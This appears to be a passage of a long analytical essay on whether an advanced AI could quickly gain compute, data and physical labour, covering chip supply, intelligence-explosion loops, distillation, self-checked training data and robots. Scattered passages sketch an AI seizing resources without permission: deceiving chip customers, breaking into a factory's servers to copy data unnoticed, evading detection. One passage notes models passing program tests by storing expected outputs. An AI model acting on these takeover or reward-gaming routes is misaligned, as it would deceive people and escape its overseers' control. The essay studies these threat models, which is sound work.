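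The scenario also assumes that growth will slow. Dean expected a shortage of advanced logic after 2027 to cut the growth in chip production, measured by area of silicon, from 65 percent a year to about 25 percent. With chips improving by 35 percent a year, new compute would then grow only about 1.7-fold annually. A later forecast by the AI Futures Project, reported in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, puts AI's power use at 300 gigawatts by 2030, about 15 times the level at the end of 2025. Europe 2031 calculates that the world's EUV machines, about 700 by 2031, could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards. It expects shortages of memory and packaging to keep output far below this.

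### Three feedback loops

These forecasts mostly treat AI as something that uses chips, but AI could also help to make them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops:

1. AI writes better software, including better training methods, and this produces better AI.
2. AI designs better chips and better ways to manufacture them. The same factories then produce more compute, which makes AI more capable.
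3. AI and robots build more chip factories and run them, which increases the number of chips.

Each loop has a delay. A developer needs about three months to train a new leading model, although smaller changes to a finished model take much less time. Installing better chip technology in factories takes months, and the factories then need many more months to produce a useful number of chips. Building a new factory takes years.

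Forethought expects AI to automate the three kinds of work in the same order. Software comes first because AI companies can watch their own staff at work, collect the training data themselves and test the results on a computer. Chip research is harder to automate because its tasks are more varied, many of its experiments are physical, and it depends on specialist knowledge that researchers outside those companies pass on in person. Production comes last because it involves everything from mining to construction, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

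The loops could drive three kinds of intelligence explosion, which differ in how many loops are needed to make progress very fast. Forethought gives rough odds that progress would keep accelerating after full automation, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. It also estimates how much each explosion could increase effective compute before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts gains in software efficiency as if they were extra chips.

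| Kind of explosion | What AI has automated | Longest delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | about 50% | 10^12 |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Many months | about 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | All of that, plus chip production | Years | about 90% | 10^23 |

The more likely explosions also take longer to start. Even an explosion that is almost certain to accelerate eventually gives little support to the speed premise if its first round takes three years.

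As with software research, progress in a loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the output. Forethought finds that each past doubling of hardware research led to about five doublings of compute per dollar. This is consistent with Thorstad's point that research on transistors became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up a steady pace over that period took about 18 times as much research, or just over four doublings. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research. The return on thinking alone would be lower, because past research budgets also bought laboratories and equipment.

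The physical limits are very far away. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts needs 10^29 operations to train, while a person learns with about 10^24. Closing that gap through better software would give five tenfold improvements, and Forethought guesses that another seven might be possible beyond the human brain. (The paper's summary gives a total of 13, not 12.) Chips could improve about a hundredfold with current kinds of technology, and might improve a millionfold if they came close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computation can use. Chip production could grow 100,000-fold using energy available on Earth, and another billionfold if machines in space captured all of the sun's output.

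Getting near these limits would take a very long time. At current efficiency, 100,000 times as many chips as existed at the end of 2025 would use about 2,000 terawatts, roughly a hundred times humanity's total energy use. The limits show that an explosion could go on for a long time once it started, but we can't infer from them whether it could begin within months.

Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak on their own, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after chip production has grown. In the bumpy scenario, software increases effective compute about a thousandfold and then stalls, and hardware slowly becomes the main source of progress. In the rapid scenario, software increases effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting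 AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips. Only the rapid scenario fits the resource-acquisition argument well, and even then the first large gain comes from software running on existing chips.

Control over the process spreads to more companies and countries as more loops join in. A software explosion needs only the chips and algorithms that a leading American company already has. An AI-technology explosion also depends on chip firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion also needs mines, builders and power companies, and could favour countries such as China or Saudi Arabia that can expand their industry quickly. An AI trying to take over this broader process without permission would have to control or deceive far more people.

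### When better chips need new factories

The chip-technology loop can provide more compute without the long wait for new factories, but only through some improvements. Forethought points out that manufacturers can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay. When ASML improves its lithography machines, however, it has to build the new machines and chipmakers have to install them before they can print any chips. The new machines also have to wait in the same production queue as everything else ASML makes.

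Forethought replies that AI would automate the quickest steps first, and that the resulting progress would help shorten the slow ones. It adds that the slowest work, such as basic materials science, contributes relatively little. That may be true of materials science, but Forethought counts ASML's research among the larger sources of progress.

Much therefore depends on how far design can improve chips without a new manufacturing process. Dean forecast that Nvidia's Rubin chip would be about 2.4 times as fast as its predecessor. He attributed a factor of 1.7 to TSMC's newer process, 1.2 to a larger chip and only 1.1 to all other improvements together. In his scenario, AI companies automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, but this raises the efficiency of the average new chip only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100.

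Designers have also nearly exhausted the gains from using shorter numbers. Halving the number of digits lets a chip do about twice as much arithmetic, but designers have already gone from 32 binary digits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. An AI might find better designs that nobody has thought of, and a chip built for one model could gain more than Dean allowed. But the evidence so far suggests that a chip-technology loop relying on existing factories would be much weaker than one that could also use new machines.

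Even an excellent new chip design takes time to raise the world's total computing power. Suppose every factory switched overnight to chips twice as powerful and the first ones entered service immediately. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, the world would have about 21 percent more computing power after three months than it would have had otherwise, and 62 percent more after a year. In practice, these gains would come later, because new chips take five to seven months to reach service. A software improvement of the same size could double the useful output of every existing chip within weeks.

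The last loop faces a different difficulty because all its parts have to grow together. Forethought argues that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so output should grow at least as fast as input. For chips, this requires more memory, packaging, lithography machines and electricity at the same time, because a shortage of any one would leave the others partly idle. In 2025, for example, memory became the bottleneck when packaging became easier to get.

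### Work that an AI could speed up

An AI that did all the thinking in the supply chain would still have to wait for much of the physical work. The table separates the thinking from the physical work, using the waiting times given earlier.

| Step | Time in 2026 | Work an AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | None for an existing design | Design, simulation, checking | Making the new chips |
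| Lithography machines | Customers seeking orders for 2030 | Design, fault-finding | Assembly, delivery, installation |
| Chip factories | Years to build, about 16 weeks from logic to shipment | Planning, finding the causes of faulty chips | Construction, installing machines |
| Memory | Booked 12 to 15 months ahead | Design, fault-finding | New production lines |
| Packaging | Booked until at least mid-2027 | Scheduling, fault-finding | New production lines |
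| Data centres | Under two years for the largest | Site selection, plans, permit applications | Official decisions, construction |
| Electricity | More than three years for a transformer | Connection studies, network planning | Equipment delivery, grid work |

Using an AI to speed up planning and paperwork would shorten a building project only modestly. If a data centre takes 24 months to complete and planning and paperwork take six of those, an AI that did this work instantly would cut the total by a quarter at most. An AI can draft a permit application in minutes, but officials still have to read it, consult the neighbours and make a decision. The AI might save more time by choosing sites that already have a strong grid connection, or by ordering generators before anyone else sees the need.

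Fault-finding looks more promising because it gets more working chips out of existing machines. If 70 percent of the chips on each wafer worked and an AI raised this to 85 percent, output would rise by 21 percent with no new factory. However, manufacturers already work hard on this, and the share of working chips cannot exceed 100 percent.

These gains are small compared with what the industry is about to produce anyway. If the 2.6-fold growth continues, manufacturers will add about 80 million H100e in 2027, more than 200,000 a day. An AI that needed 100,000 H100e would need less than half a day's output, and one that needed a million would need less than five days'. Over the next year or two, an AI could therefore get far more compute by diverting chips meant for other customers than by making factories more productive. But customers have already reserved most of those chips, so the AI would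 have to outbid them, deceive them or work for a company that is already near the front of the queue.

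## Data that can be copied, generated or only observed

An AI that has to wait for chips might still get data right away, because copying a file leaves the owner's copy intact and doesn't require a factory to expand first. A terabyte of text holds roughly 250 billion tokens, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 13 minutes. However, much of the data that would make an AI more capable doesn't exist yet, and producing it can take anywhere from seconds to years.

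How quickly an AI could learn therefore depends on how it would get the data:

- Records already exist, so the AI only has to copy them. They include books, program code, company files and answers that other AI models have written.
- Self-checked data comes from the AI's own attempts at problems whose solutions it can verify, such as proofs, computer programs and games.
- Observations come from the physical or social world, for example from drug trials, tests of new materials or a robot's attempts to fold a shirt.

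The results of a drug trial must first be observed, but once someone has recorded them, an AI can copy them instead of repeating the trial. This works only if an earlier trial addressed the question the AI is trying to answer.

### The library that AI has mostly read

Bostrom thought that a new AI might improve suddenly by learning from existing records. It might reach roughly human level with little knowledge and then read the whole internet. This is called a content overhang, the data equivalent of a compute overhang. Reading speed would be no obstacle. A cluster of 10,000 H100e could read 15 trillion tokens in about eight days, based on the speed at which one rack of GB200 chips can write, and models read faster than they write.

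Language models get their abilities by reading, so a model near human level has already read most of what was easy to find. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* anticipated this in 2014, asking why a fast-reading AI would reach human level without having read most of the internet. Another suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all until some sudden advance, but conceded that the advance would then need explaining. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, the time an AI needs to absorb a library matters less than the time people need to build a version that can make better use of it.

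Some public text remains unused. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their estimate excludes poor text and counts good text more than once, because a model can benefit from training on it repeatedly, so the amount of distinct text is smaller. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. With a hundred times as much compute, it would have needed ten times as much data under the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, or 360 trillion tokens, which is more than the central estimate of the entire usable stock. The unused text is probably also worse, since developers had good reason to start with encyclopedias, books, scientific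 papers and public code.

Most emails, company documents, medical files and laboratory notebooks have never been on the public web. What an AI could learn from them depends more on whether they record how things turned out than on their volume. Sotala cites research finding that weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians develop real expertise, largely because they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts and stockbrokers tend not to, and an analyst may never learn whether a judgement was correct. By this standard, an AI would learn much more from a chip factory's log of machine settings and faulty chips than from the same quantity of office email. Such a log also includes failures, which published papers often leave out.

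An AI that broke into the factory's servers could copy the log in minutes. No hardware would be missing and no electricity bill would be unexplained, so the theft would be harder to notice than the theft of chips. But the log would mostly be useful for running that factory or a similar one, and the AI would still have neither.

### Copying a stronger model's skills

A model's answers are also data, and a competitor can buy as many as it is willing to pay for. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". They choose questions that cover the skill they want, send them to the teacher, discard the bad answers and train the student to reproduce the rest. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

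Distillation can require only a small amount of data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Other Chinese teams have distilled more specialised skills. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such work itself.

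In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from late 2024 onwards. The companies allegedly got around bans on users in China by sending requests through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Teams of developers also allegedly shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

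Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set and, by Chan and colleagues' estimate, about a thousandth of what OpenAI's models produce in a day. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, they would cost $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing the teacher. The requests used to generate them would be hard to notice among those of ordinary customers. Copying can also be fast. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic did not release Fable 5 for general use until 9 June, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If the allegation is correct, Moonshot was training on Fable 5's outputs within three months of that release.

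Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The agencies describe it as the core of the six companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list distillation as one of several sources of American help, along with smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of US models in research. They single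 it out because its influence may be large and companies could do something about it.

The advisory doesn't show how much better the resulting models became. It gives the number of tokens only as "billions", and even an exact count wouldn't measure the improvement. It also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have mixed in data for later versions. Better evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and comparing the results.

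Distillation brings a weaker model closer to a stronger one, and for the resource-acquisition argument this direction matters more than the size of the effect. It could help a stolen or openly released model catch up in selected skills, although AsiaOne reports that it can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The most capable AI has no stronger model to learn from, but it could train smaller ones. If a smaller model did a routine task equally well with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips could run ten times as many copies on that task.

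### Problems an AI can check for itself

To go beyond existing models, an AI needs data that no teacher can supply. On problems with checkable solutions, reinforcement learning can produce it in four steps:

1. The developer, or another model, supplies a problem and an automatic way to check a solution.
2. The model writes many different attempts.
3. The checker gives each attempt a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
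4. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The process then repeats with the improved model.

One common method compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below, and training adjusts the model in proportion. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the variance of the scores is

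p × (1 − p)

This is greatest when p is one half, so the most useful problems are ones that the model can solve about half the time.

More computing power allows harder problems to be used for training data. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 16 attempts have only a 1.6 percent chance of including a success, but 10,000 attempts will include about ten. For problems of this kind, the supply of data depends mostly on computing power, so an AI that gained more chips could make more training data without asking anyone for it.

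The usefulness of generated data also depends on the quality of the checker. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a persuasive but wrong argument fails. Tests for computer programs are less strict. A program can pass by storing the expected outputs, and a model rewarded for passing may learn to write such programs. Business plans and political speeches have no comparable checker, so somebody has to judge the result or wait to see what happens.

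Mathematics is the best test of how far this method can go, because the checks are strict and take little effort. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems whose answers a computer can verify. When Epoch AI launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

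Those problems had known answers, but AI has since done just as well on problems that didn't. Djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which a large enough search can find, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

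Developers also used larger models, more compute and better methods over this period, so nobody can say how much of the progress came from self-checked data. The results, none of which required a laboratory, do show that an AI can go beyond its training data, since that data did not contain the solution to an open problem.

An AI could generate its own data for AI research, the field that matters most for further improvement, but some of that data would take a great deal of compute and time. It can test in seconds whether a program runs, but testing a new training method at the frontier may take a three-month run on a large part of a company's chips.

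### Observations that take years

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), the company announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, had received the drug on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but testing whether a drug protects people's lungs for a year requires giving it to patients and observing them for that long.

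More money would shorten some parts of a trial. A company could open more hospitals to recruit patients sooner, and an AI could prepare the paperwork. The number of patients depends mainly on how strong the effect is. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two equal groups needs about

n = 16 / d²

patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of half a standard deviation needs 64 patients per group, while one half as large needs 256. An AI that designed a better drug could make do with a smaller trial, but the patients in it would still need time to get better or worse.

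Some scientists already report that testing is holding them back. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow because ideas have become easier to produce, even if testing hasn't slowed. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

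Better thinking can get more out of each test. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and one in ten works. If an AI supplies fifty ideas a month instead of ten, forty go untested and the laboratory still makes one discovery. If the AI also chooses which ideas to test, and one in three of those works, the same equipment yields more than three discoveries a month. Perfect choices would yield five, because only about five of the fifty ideas work. More or better ideas could raise that to ten, the most the laboratory can test. After that, only more or faster testing would help.

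Many experiments are much faster than a drug trial. The commercial laboratories in Yudkowsky's scenario could return results in 72 hours, allowing about 120 rounds a year with hundreds of tests in each. An AI with money could run experiments in many laboratories at once. Data would be hardest to gather quickly where each test depends on the result of the last, or where the thing being tested changes slowly.

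Simulation can replace some observations. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that it could not replace most of them, because most simulations of the systems that matter would need an impossible amount of computation. This argument is too sweeping for systems whose rules people know well, such as a chess game or a computer network, but it is stronger for living cells and human societies. Even with good rules, a simulation needs measurements to start from. Sotala gives the example of weather forecasts, where small initial errors grow until they spoil the prediction. For many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements.

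Robots need both kinds of data. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg pointed out that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model. No comparable store of robot experience exists. A thousand robots working around the clock would take a century to record that many hours, and 100,000 robots would take a year. The comparison is loose, because an hour of video and touch differs greatly from an hour of reading, and robots may need far less data. Simulation has worked well for walking and flying, but it works less well for handling objects, because friction, soft materials and slight errors of grip are hard to model. Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so they could collect data while they worked.

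### Whether learning needs contact with the world

Critics of a fast takeoff have long argued that knowledge can't grow as quickly as computing power. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) argues that a fast takeoff is unlikely because intelligence depends on knowledge as well as resources, and gaining knowledge requires interaction with the world, which limits how fast it can happen. Hibbard adds that early human-level systems would be hard to hide, because other people could notice their use of resources and their interactions.

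Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made a more detailed but narrower argument. He started from Bostrom's equation, in which improvement equals effort divided by difficulty. If the difficulty stays constant while an AI's effort grows with its intelligence I, intelligence grows exponentially. But if the difficulty also rises with intelligence, then

rate of improvement = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

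where a, b, c and d are positive constants. As I grows, this rate approaches a/c, so intelligence rises at a nearly steady pace and there is no explosion.

Benthall then asked how hard it would be for an AI to get better at prediction, which most other skills depend on. He used Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data D, P(H|D) is its probability afterwards, and P(D|H) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true. An AI could do the calculation more accurately or faster, start from better initial probabilities, or get better data. Benthall argued that accuracy can't exceed perfection, that hardware limits speed, and that an AI can't use intelligence to improve its initial probabilities because, by definition, it holds them before it sees any evidence. Only data has no upper limit, and an AI can't collect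 it entirely on its own.

If a drug has a 10 percent chance of working, and a trial gives a result that is eight times as likely for a working drug as for a useless one, the probability that it works rises to 47 percent. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 88 percent. Even an AI that does this arithmetic in a nanosecond has to wait for the second trial to end before it can raise its estimate above 47 percent.

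Benthall called the difficulty of collecting data unknown because it depends on the environment, whereas Hibbard claimed that collecting data must be slow. Benthall's analysis also counts less against the resource-acquisition argument than it may seem to, because it addresses an AI that improves by rewriting its own software. He concludes that such a system "would need foremost to acquire faster hardware and better data". The resource-acquisition argument is about gaining those things, so the dispute becomes how much hardware and data is available and whether an AI could get access to it.

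Sotala replied that learning needs feedback, but that this need not come from live contact. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They predict the master's next move and then look it up. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. An AI could similarly study human behaviour by predicting what people will do next in videos, forums and emails. Sotala thought that mathematics and software security would need little beyond reading material. Physics would probably need new experiments, but an AI could begin with the fields that were quickest to learn and might gain enough capability from those alone.

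The mathematics results strongly support Sotala and reveal a gap in Benthall's analysis. An ideal Bayesian reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including every theorem, so it would learn nothing from mathematical research. Real systems are far from that ideal. Benthall showed that accuracy and speed have limits, but not that AI was close to them, and AI has since solved dozens of famous problems without any new observations.

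Sotala's case is weaker for human behaviour. A recording shows how a customer answered one offer, but not how the same customer would have answered a different one. A commenter under the *Critique* made the related point that data about a world that doesn't contain the AI may help it less than data from its own interactions. An AI that studied a million recorded negotiations would learn a lot about how people negotiate with one another, but it might still misjudge how they would treat an AI.

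Hibbard is closer to the truth about medicine and much of engineering, as the rentosertib trial illustrates. An AI that followed Sotala's plan could quickly become superhuman at mathematics and programming but still depend on other people's laboratories for new medicines and materials. It might not be superhuman at most kinds of work, but it could still be dangerous, especially if it was also good at breaking into computers.

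Hibbard's claim that an AI's interactions would expose it also applies more in some fields than others. A Phase 3 trial needs hospitals, patients and a regulator's approval. Distillation needs only an account, and the six Chinese companies are said to have continued it since late 2024 by spreading their requests across providers. An AI working on proofs with its own chips wouldn't have to contact anyone.

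## Robots, human hands and self-expanding industry

An AI that needs a drug trial, a chip factory or a new cooling pump must rely on people or machines for the physical work. If it controlled those workers or machines, it could run its own experiments, build things and repair the hardware it runs on. With good enough machines, it could also manage without people, which would make it much harder to control. A data centre depends on technicians to replace failed parts and on a power company to supply electricity, so an AI that drove these people away would soon stop working unless it had machines to do their jobs.

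An advanced AI could direct people, operate existing machines or build new ones. Directing people takes money or authority and can start the same day. A thousand workers at $30 an hour would cost about $60 million a year, a quarter of a year's rent for 10,000 H100e at October's prices. Operating existing machines could be just as quick, but somebody else owns them, and most can do only the job they were designed for. Building new machines is the slowest option, but it is the only one that could keep growing after the AI had hired every willing worker and taken over every suitable machine.

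### Whether a body makes an AI more capable

A robot mostly lets an AI use abilities it already has. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, four leading language models followed instructions and judged positions better than models designed for robots, but did worse at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. Xinzhiyuan's *Upset at RoboColiseum!* describes how one model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could already move the arms well enough and lacked only the practical knowledge of where to grip.

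An AI with a body can gain such knowledge by seeing the results of its actions. The testers also had a model put a block into a box in four layouts. It succeeded in all four when it could see a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without the record. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful move. An AI with thousands of robots could collect many such records, which are much scarcer than text.

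Models also seem to need specific training to control robots well. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control software, compared 21 language models and found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher at robot control than its coding scores predicted, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival. General intelligence didn't explain the gap either. Playground believes developers have started training their models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results.

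Physical work is also a large part of what people do. An AI that outperformed every scientist and lawyer but couldn't fix a roof, or get one fixed, would not be superhuman across most kinds of work. It could get the roof fixed by hiring a roofer, which would add to what Jebari and Lundborg call its techne without making it any cleverer.

### Robots in use today

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a fixed movement. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, the researcher Damon Binder points out that such arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't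 see or think, so people had to program every motion in advance at great cost. Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that machines can do skilled work when something competent controls them.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimated in *The Industrial Explosion* that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 in total, including tens of thousands of small robots meant for companionship or conversation. In 2025, manufacturers made on the order of 10,000 humanoids that could do physical work. Price is no longer the main obstacle, since the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500.

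In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the ten household and industrial tasks used in the test. Each model practised each task five times, kept the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

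Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and every model could walk the robot to a goal. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. All the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

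Simulations leave out wear and injuries, and cloth is hard to simulate. The success rate also doesn't reflect how long the robot took. On a test with real robots, Playground found that the best language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens, so the tokens alone cost about $230 an hour. Binder's essay assumes a human worker costs $30 an hour, and a human would also finish sooner.

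Robots are improving quickly. According to Playground, the best system's odds of outscoring a 2024 model had doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace lasted a year, the best system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes and for about $12 each. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend covers only three months and depends heavily on two models, so planning around it would be rash. At $12 for three minutes, the robot would still cost $240 an hour, although it would finish ten times as many tasks in that hour.

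Google DeepMind has tested robots in working factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. *DeepMind Releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (ifeng Tech, 2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and packed them into matching containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second DeepMind model kept track of the whole job. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time.

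DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving. A 96 percent success rate could mean 24 of 25 attempts or 2,400 of 2,500, and the larger sample would be much stronger evidence. The meaning of the figure also depends on what counts as one attempt. If the robots placed each bracket correctly 96 percent of the time, they would complete a set of ten without a mistake only about two times in three (0.96^10 = 0.66).

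The job was also narrow, and the robots needed extra training for it. According to Song's *Google Launches Its Strongest Robot Model* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of this training greatly improved performance and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. The same model was less reliable on other tasks. Zhidongxi's *Google Serves Up Its Strongest Robot Model* (2026) reports success rates of 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model's rates were 0, 29 and 0 percent.

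Robots have recently surprised some experts. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes setting tasks that he expected to need a sense of touch, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots did them within months using only cameras. A model had learned each task from recordings of someone operating the robot remotely hundreds of times. But forecasts of household robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

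### People directed by AI

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI makes physical production grow faster and faster. They assume that AI workers are plentiful and as good as the best human experts, but no better. They divide the process into three stages, though these might overlap or an AI might skip one.

In the first stage, people do the physical work under AI direction. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Making ordinary workers as productive as the best could double output. In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the average produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as an average worker. Better management could triple output, since firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Output could double again if office workers took up physical jobs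 once AI had taken over their old ones. Multiplying these three factors gives twelve, or roughly ten.

These factors probably overlap. A very productive firm may owe part of its lead to good workers, so multiplying the gains from better workers by the gains from better firms counts some gains twice. Machines also limit what a well-directed crew can do. One commenter on the essay noted that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions would add little there.

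Others thought the estimate was too low. David Manheim argued that the best workers may be many times better than the average, which a bell curve would not reflect. Another commenter suggested that a company in India could hire many low-paid workers and use AI training to make them far more productive. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that their estimate fits the United States better than poorer countries. But they said that other things may hold those countries back, and that it's unclear whether instructions alone can make ordinary workers as productive as the best.

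Current AI systems aren't ready for this kind of management. Binder compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Once AI could do it, directing people would be the fastest way to expand its physical reach, because the workers, tools and buildings already exist. It would also be the most visible way, because workers talk to each other, can refuse instructions and have to be paid.

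### Factories that copy themselves

In the second stage, robots build more robots, along with the factories, power stations and other equipment they need. Human labour no longer limits growth, so the important number is the doubling time, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways.

One method is to calculate how long a robot must work to pay for itself. In Binder's example, a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker on $30 an hour earns its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. But making more robots also requires mines, steelworks, chip factories and electricity, all of which must double too.

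The other method therefore looks at whole factories. It compares the value a factory adds each year, meaning its sales minus the materials and services it buys, with the cost of its land, buildings and equipment. As a rough formula,

doubling time = value of equipment and buildings / (value added each year × share reinvested)

If every dollar of equipment adds a dollar of value a year, and all of that value goes into making more equipment, the stock of equipment doubles in about a year. AI could shorten the doubling time by running the factories better. Davidson and Hadshar considered a sixfold reduction, combining the gains from better workers and better-run firms, but thought it aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly.

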